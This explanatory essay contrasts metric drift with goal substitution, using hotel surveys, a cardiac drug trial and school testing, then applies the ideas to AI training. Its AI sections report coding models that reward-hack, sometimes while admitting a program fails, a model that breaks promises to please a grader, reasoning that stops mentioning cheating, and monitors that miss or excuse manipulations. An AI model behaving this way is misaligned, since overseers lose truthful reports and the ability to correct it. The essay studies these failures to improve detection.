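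A detection rate of zero therefore doesn't establish goal substitution on its own. A bad forwarding rule could hide all 50 failures from managers who would have been appalled by them. Whether the rule itself is evidence of substitution depends on why the chain adopted it. If the chain stopped forwarding high scorers' comments to save time, it made an ordinary mistake about which information to pass on. If it stopped because it defines good service as a score of 10, it has built the substitution into its procedures, even if no duty manager agrees with that definition. The tester can tell head office about the nine stays and see whether it changes the rule.

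### Records that leave the failure out

Reviewers can also read everything they receive and still miss a failure because the record doesn't contain it. A study of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, gives an example. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and an agent can sometimes get the score without doing the task. In one case, one agent worked out its answer from the data and another copied it from a published key. Both received full marks, and nothing in the finished answer distinguished them.

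*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could detect such cheating from the task description, the agent's record of its work and the recorded outcome. The test used 40 runs that people had already classified. Over three trials, the model's average accuracy was 36.4%. By majority verdict, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

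The model therefore flagged honest runs more often than dishonest ones. Forty runs are too few to show that it generally does so, but they give no sign that it can usefully tell the two apart. The false accusations also show why a tester needs good cases as well as bad ones. If Zheng and colleagues had looked only at dishonest runs, the model would have seemed merely too lenient.

Their full system adds evidence from the machinery that runs the benchmark, such as which files the agent could reach, what it passed to the scoring program and where the score came from. In a separate set of 144 runs, the system reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 96% of those. It flagged 50 of 60 runs that replayed known cheating and 3 of 84 honest ones. The two accuracy figures come from different runs, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure what the extra evidence adds. But the extra evidence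 plausibly explains the gap, because a record of an agent's work shows what it tried to do but often not whether the attempt affected its score. Training can make the record even less informative if it teaches the agent to leave out signs of cheating.

The comparison group from the first test is therefore useful here too. If people who never worked under the survey can't find the failure in the missed files either, the chain needs better records, and the result is weak evidence about its managers.

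### Deaths that ordinary practice could not reveal

Missing evidence led to deaths in one example from medicine. People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart produces frequent extra beats. In the 1980s doctors had drugs, including encainide and flecainide, that suppressed those beats, but nobody had established that suppressing them prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did.

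The trial first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and monitored their hearts. In 1,727 of them, or 75%, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main stage, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already counted as a success on the proxy.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped the part of the trial that used these drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

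A doctor treating 30 such patients would have seen two or three deaths in ten months instead of one. Each patient had recently had a heart attack, so each death already had an obvious explanation, and the heart recordings showed that the drug was working. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were no more common on the drugs. The investigators saw the harm only when they compared deaths between two randomly assigned groups.

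Nobody had seen these failures or relabelled them. Cardiologists still knew that the purpose was to keep patients alive. They ran a trial that counted deaths and accepted its result over the heart recordings. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should give up treatment designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias. If the profession had substituted rhythm for survival, it would have had no reason to count the deaths or to stop prescribing the drugs.

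### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a substitute endpoint, such as a heart recording, can stand in for the outcome that matters. His definition requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the substitute also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let *T* be the true outcome, *S* the substitute and *Z* the treatment a patient receives. Besides asking that *S* help to predict *T*, Prentice's main working condition is

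P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the substitute. Once we know a patient's reading on the substitute, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us further predict their outcome.

Suppose that 4% of patients with frequent extra beats die within ten months, compared with 2% of patients without them. If Prentice's condition held, these percentages would apply whatever drug the patients took. A drug that suppressed the beats would then lower its patients' death rate from 4% towards 2%, and could not raise it. In the real trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. The drugs must have affected survival in a way the heart recordings did not capture.

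Nobody can check the condition from heart recordings alone, because *T* appears on both sides of the equation. Someone has to compare deaths among treated and untreated patients with similar recordings. Showing that the drug has no further effect on deaths is harder than showing that it is dangerous, because a small trial that finds no effect may have missed one. Even if the condition holds for one drug, it may not hold for the next, which may act on the body differently. Similarly, a hotel chain that introduces a new bonus has to use something other than the survey to check whether the survey still tracks service.

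### Auditing school tests

Schools can check test scores with an *audit test*, which covers the same subject as the official test. Teachers have not prepared pupils for it, and nothing depends on the result. If scores rise on the official test but not on the audit test, the official scores have probably risen more than the learning they are supposed to measure, which is called *score inflation*.

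Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, audited a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in school years and tenths of a year, and a typical third-grader tested in spring would get 3.7.

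| Year | Test | Median school's score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, as an audit | 3.83 |

Official results showed a drop when the new test arrived and then a full recovery. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. When the same pupils took both tests in 1990, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on the official test and at the 51st on the old one. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test.

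Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so Koretz and colleagues also gave some of them a second version of the official test with nothing at stake. The scores were within one month or two percentile points of the official ones, so low effort is an unlikely explanation. The change in the pupil population was also too small to explain the decline. The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as the official one but different kinds of question, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. In mathematics, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on this test. They seem to have learned to answer a particular kind of question without learning as much mathematics as their scores implied.

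The evidence for reading was weaker. Pupils who took both tests scored at the 42nd percentile on the official test and the 38th on the old one, although the schools' scores on the old test had again fallen by about four months since 1986.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that this study used an unidentified district and unidentified tests, and disputes that high stakes cause inflation. The secrecy does prevent anyone from repeating the study in the same place. Two tests may also measure different things. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) point out that a gap between them can reflect real differences in what pupils have learned, as well as teaching to the test. They also cite a study of 26 states in which gains on state tests between 2003 and 2005 exceeded gains on a national test by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to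 about the 53rd, so the gap in Koretz's district may be unusually large.

Different content is a less convincing explanation in Kentucky. Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on the national assessment, Koretz told Education Week (2008). *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* reports that the state had based its test partly on the national assessment's frameworks, and concludes that the gains were substantially inflated.

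An audit test can reveal failures without showing whether anyone in the schools had noticed them. There is some evidence that teachers in Kentucky had. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. These teachers could still distinguish higher scores from learning, even though the published results showed only progress.

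In the earlier study, one district withdrew weeks before the audit because it feared the political consequences of being identified. Its officials evidently thought a second test could count against them, which suggests that they did not regard the official score as conclusive, though they may only have feared bad publicity. An investigator could look for substitution by showing a superintendent both sets of results. It would be reassuring if the superintendent replied, "We need to find out what our pupils didn't learn." A superintendent who replied, "The old test must be wrong, because our scores have gone up every year," would be using the score to dismiss the evidence against it.

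### When the idea of failure changes

Suppose the hotel chain plants 50 failures in 2026 and managers notice fewer than they did in 2016. The managers may be receiving less information, or they may have come to regard an uncleaned room as acceptable. Anchors, the fixed cases with recorded judgements, help to distinguish these explanations. If today's managers judge the anchors differently from the recorded judgements, the cases can't be the reason, because they haven't changed.

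*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this to companies that use one AI model to judge another's answers. When the scores fall, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter after an unannounced update. Li's method sets aside up to 200 answers that people have already rated and has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings moves, the judge has changed.

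The method also has to avoid false alarms, since any gap will vary by chance. Li treats the problem as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the gap has moved, and the alarm is raised if the money grows a hundredfold. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the chance of this ever happening is at most one in a hundred. Each of the five qualities being scored has two gamblers, one for each direction in which it could move, so the chance that any of the ten ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%. The common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test after every new observation. On the same data, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

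Li replaced the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, with another version that was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every fifth item, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A lenient judge is especially relevant to hidden failures because it makes the product look better, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. A stricter judge makes the product look worse. When Li used a much harsher judge with only 50 anchors, re-scored after every twentieth item, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A hotel chain that adds one old file a year to each manager's pile would probably learn about a change of standard too late.

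People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, then choose one, declare a tie or reject both as bad. They analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly. The rejection rate rose for every one of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

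The models were fixed, but each voter wrote a new prompt, so the answers varied and harder prompts could explain some of the rise. After adjustments for the prompts' language, content, length and difficulty, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, and it also appeared when the same voters judged the same pair more than a month apart. Chen and colleagues note that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would make a stricter anchor. They can't tell whether voters had raised their threshold or had begun to notice more flaws, and they suggest testing this using answers with known flaws. Voters who catch more of the flaws than before are reading more closely, whereas voters who catch the same flaws but reject more of the answers have raised their threshold.

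The standard changed, but this doesn't look like goal substitution. Voters were rejecting work they would once have accepted, so failures became easier to see. When a score has replaced the goal, we expect people to accept high-scoring cases they used to reject.

Voters' comparisons also held steady while their verdicts on what was acceptable changed. In 2024, when people chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. This matters for combining the two tests because managers compare hotels in the first, while the second depends on what they will accept. A manager could correctly choose the better of two bad hotels and still record both as satisfactory.

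An anchor can go out of date too. In 2011, a panel may have failed any stay without daily room cleaning, while a manager in 2026 may accept one because the guest chose to skip cleaning to save water. That could be a deliberate change of standard. It would be more worrying if the manager's reason were "The guest gave us a 10". Li recommends having people re-label the anchors from time to time. The chain should also keep the original judgements, since managers who have come to equate service with the score would otherwise write their new standard into the anchor.

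### Reading the two tests together

Cardiologists before the trial would probably have passed the first test, though their routine failed the second. They could recognise survival as a better measure than heart rhythm, but ordinary practice couldn't show them the deaths. Kentucky's teachers seem to have been in a similar position, except that they suspected the problem and nobody else could see it from the published scores. In both cases the remedy was to get evidence to people who could still use it.

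Managers may also show the opposite combination, choosing between two measures no better than chance but still reporting every uncleaned room. They may have kept a rough idea of service that is enough to recognise clear failures but not to make close comparisons, or they may be following a checklist that someone else wrote. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can use an actor or an invented file to plant a failure that isn't on the checklist, such as night staff refusing to help a guest during a medical emergency. Managers who notice it are relying on more than the checklist.

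Failing both tests is the strongest evidence of goal substitution, but the tester must still rule out poor files and blocked information as explanations. In the table, passing the second test means noticing most planted failures without flagging many good cases.

| Can people recognise a better measure? | Do planted failures show? | Likely diagnosis | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The measure works, or has drifted while people still judge it by the target property. Some people may be gaming it. | People noticed only blatant failures, or guessed which cases were planted. Or they now accept anchor cases that they once rejected, and their only reason is the score. |
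| Yes | No | Failures go unseen, or people see them and hide them under pressure. The institution's rules may treat the score as the goal even if its staff do not. | People read the evidence in the missed cases and sincerely recorded successes, so in daily work they let the score overrule the judgement they showed in the blind pairs. |
| No | Yes | People have kept a rough standard that catches clear failures, or they follow a checklist without understanding its purpose. | Outsiders also fail to recognise the better measure, so the files were probably uninformative. Or people noticed only failures that the score also penalises, which points towards substitution. |
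| No | No | Goal substitution, especially if wrong choices follow the score and people relabel failures as successes. | Outsiders do just as badly with the same files, or the missed failures never reached anyone. Or people changed the goal openly, for reasons other than the score, and can still state the old one. |

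## Applying the tests to trained AI systems

AI developers can face a purer form of the hotel chain's problem, because they use their score to train the system as well as to judge it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another model. Its score, called the reward, is a proxy for the work the developer wants. *Reward hacking*, or cheating for short, means earning a high reward without doing that work.

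Goal substitution could occur in the model, if training leads it to aim at satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. It could also occur in the graders, whether people or models, if they come to treat whatever scores well as good work. An investigator should check for these separately, because programmers who can recognise good code can still train a model that pursues test scores, and a model that works honestly can have a grader that would have accepted cheating.

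### A model that learned to recognise cheating

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) came close to running the first test on a model. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on about 3,200 programming problems. They rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes they knew about. They held back a complete suite and used it only to check whether the programs worked. A program counted as cheating if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the incomplete suite but less than 0.1 on the complete one.

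The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 around training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were cheating. A developer who had only the incomplete suite would have thought training had succeeded.

Beigi and colleagues also kept a fixed set of cheating programs and recorded how the model's reasoning treated them at different stages of training.

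| Training step | Treats the cheating program as correct | Admits that it fails | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| 80 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 200 | 14% | 74% | 12% |

The programs were the same each time, so the change must have come from the model. It became better at recognising failure as it cheated more, the opposite of what we would expect from a hotel manager who has come to equate service with the score. Early in training, the model justified a cheating program in its reasoning as a legitimate solution. In a late example, it wrote that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway.

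A model that represents both the task and the tests can look for places where they differ, although a model can also stumble on a loophole without being able to tell a working program from a broken one. Beigi and colleagues asked the model separately whether a program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two other AI models scored the answers, and their labels matched human ones in 92% of the cases that people checked. The model became able to answer these questions in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained cheating, meaning a rate of at least 25% in two successive checks, began only at about step 164.

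The answers also helped predict later cheating. Snapshots of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later. Snapshots that already cheated 15–30% of the time but did poorly on the questions cheated only 25% of the time after 20 steps.

The experiment falls short of a full first test. The table covers only cheating programs, so a model that had grown suspicious of every program would have produced the same trend. To rule that out, we would need to know how often the model wrongly rejected honest programs. One of the questions hinted at an answer by asking how a program might pass despite failing, but the hint was the same at every stage, so it can't explain why the answers changed. The model also judged single programs instead of choosing between measures. A tester could go further by giving it the hotel managers'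 test, using pairs of programs that the two suites rank differently and program length as the decoy.

It is also unclear how often training has this result. In Beigi's experiments, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating only 8% of the time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for ways to do it.

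### Recognising failure without avoiding it

At about step 180, when the model was cheating 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training them with different rewards. One copy was rewarded using the complete suite. Its cheating rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. But its answers about the fixed cheating programs hardly changed, and it still did well on all three questions for about 73% of those programs. After 80 steps, the researchers switched this copy back to the faulty reward. Sustained cheating returned after 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

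Some speed-up is unsurprising, because the copy had already learned the loopholes that the original model had to find. For diagnosis, it matters more that the copy recognised cheating about equally well whether it cheated 40% or 3% of the time, so an investigator could not have predicted from the first test alone which rate to expect.

In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, and 85–91% of the cheating then used the remaining one. The model had evidently learned something more flexible than a single trick. Recognition and behaviour also diverged in a comparison between models. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 did best on the three questions but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the cheating without removing the underlying ability.

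METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported a similar split in 2025. Models that had cheated on its tasks disavowed the behaviour when METR asked whether it matched what the user intended. This is weaker evidence than a blind choice, because a model could infer from the question that something is wrong, and may have learned which reply sounds responsible. But it still counts against the idea that the models cheated only because they misunderstood the user.

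For people, passing the first test is reassuring. The law dean who could still pick out the better future lawyer had a standard to return to once the ranking stopped counting test scores. We can't assume that a model has such a standard to return to. The training that improved its ability to recognise failure may also have taught it to put the score first whenever the score and the task conflict. A model can therefore describe a failure accurately and still treat a high score as the goal, so an investigator needs to test separately what it pursues.

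### Whose preferences the model follows

A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user asked for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example where the reward and the request conflict. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. A single example like this proves little, because a capable model may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers hope to see.

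Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore puts the information into the model's training instead of the prompt. The researchers generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the user or developer prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents that reverse the preferences, then give both copies the same tasks.

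The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users'. If they said only that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, a model that began using them might be serving the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. If the documents also say that users prefer single quotation marks, switching to double ones can't be a way of serving users.

Let *R*₁ be how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that learned that the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't. Let *R*₂ be how often it appears in the work of the copy that learned the reverse. The measure is the gap

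*R*₁ − *R*₂.

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and near zero for one that ignores both. To compare features, the researchers first convert the rates to log-odds, so that changes are still visible when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weaker training and to the starting model's lean toward the grader. They may be right, but in that case a change in the gap between two versions of a model is more trustworthy than the size of any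 single gap.

They then tested four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to all authority. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

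The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the work. When the late snapshot had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The rates for an early snapshot were much closer, at 40% and 24%. A second honesty task, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

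The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, so the same model could behave very differently under another grader or with none. Someone who saw only the 9% would have missed this and judged the snapshot fairly trustworthy. The absolute rates deserve less weight than the gaps, because all the documents discussed honesty and may have made it more salient to the model. The researchers suspect this is why both groups of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early snapshot.

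Højmark and colleagues call this dependence on beliefs about the grader *reward-seeking*. Their definition covers a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, which resembles goal substitution. It also covers a model that seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, which is closer to gaming. The gap doesn't distinguish these cases, but it can show that a model puts the grader's preference ahead of the developer's on a particular kind of task, which is more than the first test can establish.

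### Separating cheating from honest failure

Højmark's method requires retraining the model, which outsiders usually can't do. They may have only a record in which the score overstates the real progress. This doesn't show that the model was pursuing the score, because ordinary mistakes can have the same effect.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) separates the two by repairing one step and recomputing the score. The same idea would work for a hotel survey. Suppose a hotel scores 9.2 despite poor service, and a receptionist is known to have coached some guests. Head office could remove the coached replies and recalculate the average. If it dropped to 8.1, the coaching had inflated the score. If it stayed at 9.2, the survey must have missed the poor service for some other reason.

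Kezendirane's AI agents had to match fictional orders against delivery records. They could see a completion score, while a private checker determined whether the matches were correct. The task allowed two known kinds of manipulation. For each attempt, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the task, undid any manipulation in the final result and recalculated the score.

In each of three scripted illustrations, an agent scored a perfect 1.0 but handled only half of the orders correctly. One agent had tried to process every order and made mistakes. There was no manipulation to undo, so its score stayed at 1.0. The other two had each used one of the manipulations, and undoing it cut their scores to 0.5. Neither the original scores nor the true progress could have distinguished the three cases.

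The repair shows that an action inflated the score but not why the agent took it. As Kezendirane acknowledges, a confused agent and one taking a deliberate shortcut would receive the same label. The agent's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted either. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that when models misreport their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive and says little more than that they will now summarise what they did. Combining the repair with Højmark's method would help, since a confused agent should keep making the same mistake whatever it has learned about the grader.

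### Training that removes the signs of failure

Developers also need to know whether failures will show up in ordinary use. They rely partly on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor shown only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. The reasoning is useful evidence only as long as training doesn't change what the model writes about its cheating.

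Google measured such a change in an existing small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the reasoning used words associated with cheating 61% less often, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheating that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

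Suppose that the number of cheating solutions also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The cheating would have appeared in the reasoning for about 89 solutions at the start and about 80 at the end. A developer who counted only those solutions would have seen cheating fall by 10% when it had actually risen by 26%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger fall.

Google also examined a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. This is a single comparison between small runs, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

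After the training, Google's researchers still had the same idea of cheating and could recognise a shortcut. They saw the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who took less talk of shortcuts as proof of fewer shortcuts would have replaced the goal with the proxy, and the training would then have kept removing evidence the developer could have used to correct the mistake.

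OpenAI had given a similar warning in its 2025 research. According to Naru News, penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but didn't end it, and the remaining cheating was no longer visible in the reasoning. Google's stated policy is to avoid "training directly against our monitors", according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Models can leave things out of their reasoning without any such penalty. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In Beigi's experiment too, the model often didn't mention loopholes in its ordinary reasoning but revealed that it knew about them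 when asked directly.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study in which more than 13 models were given instructions about their reasoning, such as not to use a certain word. Most followed them less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in only 0.3% of long chains of thought. This makes it less likely that today's models routinely disguise their reasoning on purpose, though Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does much better on this measure. The result is less reassuring about the effect Google measured, because training can gradually make some kinds of reasoning rarer even if the model could not have avoided them on request.

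Training can also make failures easier to see. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin) describes a method that trains models to report when a cue in the prompt has influenced their answer. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but they almost always admitted it. A developer who relied on these admissions would still have to check them against cases where the cheating is known from other evidence, because later training could make models less likely to admit cheating.

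### Graders that miss or excuse the failure

Even a complete record is of little use if the grader can't recognise the failure in it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made its wrong answers harder for people to catch. Approval could therefore rise without a matching improvement in the answers.

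This finding doesn't establish that the graders had lost their standard. Someone who approves a persuasive wrong answer may still want a correct one, and would change the verdict after seeing the mistake. To test for substitution, an investigator could show the graders clearly that an answer they had approved was wrong. A grader who defended the answer by saying people had rated it highly would be using approval as the standard. The distinction is harder to draw if those approvals are used to train the next grader, which would learn the mistakes as examples of good work.

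Developers now give much of the monitoring to other AI models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 5,021 examples of honest and cheating work. The two best with complete results were right about 93% of the time. But on records of many-step tasks involving tools, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other material, and they missed many more of the cheating cases. Those records also differed in other ways, including length and the kind of cheating, so tool use may not be the cause. But they are closer to the work that developers increasingly give to AI agents.

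Kezendirane's study tested monitors on 60 attempts by one agent, including 14 in which the agent tried to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. With one set of instructions, a small monitor caught 13 of the 14 manipulations but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures as manipulation. With another, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 manipulations. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 and wrongly flagged one attempt. These figures are rough because there were only 14 manipulations.

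Kezendirane then planted a kind of manipulation that the instructions didn't name. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 cases and none of 25 new ones. It judged the first 5 cases 20 times in total, in several formats and with different instructions. In 16 of those judgements, it described the agent's actions accurately but classed the result as unfinished work instead of manipulation, even when the instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. The hotel chain's duty managers made a similar mistake when they read a guest's complaint and recorded the stay as a success. The cause may differ, since nothing suggests that Gemini had come to value this score. It may have had too narrow an idea of manipulation.

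With the full record, the small monitor flagged all 25 new cases and none of 25 honest ones that looked similar. But its explanations described things that had not happened, and when Kezendirane gave it extra evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest cases. Its perfect result was therefore a poor guide to whether it could recognise unfamiliar manipulations. A simple program that looked for the two known manipulations caught all 14 original attempts, with one false alarm. Model monitors are needed mainly for manipulations that nobody has anticipated, and the other, better monitor excused those.

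More information can make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to find violations by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier monitor had benefited from the same kind of information. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the newer one got worse or give the number of records used in the comparison. A plausible cause is that the written reasoning contained an innocent explanation, which the monitor accepted. The institute also warns that models from one family may share blind spots.

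These weaknesses affect how we should read reports that models now cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark by the company Gray Swan on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and several other companies' models exceeded 10%. The differences between models are encouraging, but the absolute rates depend on how much cheating the benchmark detects. A measured rate of 0.8% implies a true rate of about 1.1% if the benchmark catches 70% of cases, but about 13% if it catches only 6%. Gray Swan could narrow that range by planting known cases of cheating, including unfamiliar kinds, among the records and counting how many its checks find.

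## Why substitution is harder to reverse than drift

People correct a measure when they notice that it is wrong. A hotel manager reads a complaint about a stay that scored 10, sees a gap between the score and the service, and changes the survey to catch similar stays. The gap shrinks, so the manager has less reason to make further changes. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat uses it to heat a room until it reaches the set temperature.

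In metric drift, the measure becomes unreliable but the goal stays the same, so someone who brings a better measure years later can still find that the goal isn't being met. In goal substitution, the goal itself shifts towards current results. A better measure then doesn't help, because the results now match the goal. Similarly, if a thermostat's setting slips down to the temperature of a cold room, the heating switches off, and a more accurate thermometer won't turn it back on.

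### Ten bad stays that scored well

A small model makes the difference more precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real organisations.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 high-scoring stays were bad by the standard the chain had when it introduced the survey. Call this number the true error, *b*, with a starting value *b₀* of 10. Let *s* be the number of those stays that managers have come to regard as good, which starts at 0. The perceived error is the number they still regard as bad:

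*e* = *b* − *s*.

Each period, managers improve the survey so that it catches a fraction *k* of the errors they perceive, which lowers *b* by *ke*. They also get used to a fraction *a* of those errors, which raises *s* by *ae*. The table compares a fixed standard (*a* = 0) with a moving one (*a* = 0.2), using *k* = 0.3 for both.

| Period | Fixed standard: true and perceived error | Moving standard: true error *b* | Moving standard: shift *s* | Moving standard: perceived error *e* |
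|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With the moving standard, the perceived error halves each period, because managers fix 30% of it and get used to another 20%. It therefore goes to zero. Of the original 10 errors, managers fix some and accept the others in the ratio *k* to *a*, so the true error that remains for good is

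*b₀* × *a* / (*k* + *a*) = 10 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 4.

If *a* = 0, nothing remains. Working faster helps only if managers fix errors faster without getting used to them faster, because doubling both *k* and *a* still leaves 4.

The moving standard also makes progress look faster. After three periods, managers with a moving standard perceive 1.25 errors, compared with 3.43 for managers with a fixed one. If head office judged the two groups by how many problems they reported, it would prefer the group whose hotels had more bad stays.

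Suppose nobody corrects anything, so *k* = 0. The true error stays at 10, but the perceived error falls by a fifth each period, reaching about 2.1 in period 7 and 1.7 in period 8. A check that detects only gaps above 2 must therefore happen before period 8 to catch the error. With a fixed standard, the same check would detect the gap of 10 in any period.

Delay does lasting damage for the same reason. If managers don't start correcting until period 5, they perceive about 3.3 errors and eventually fix 60% of those, leaving a true error of about 8 instead of 4. A chain with a fixed standard would also have more bad stays during the delay, but it could still eliminate the error.

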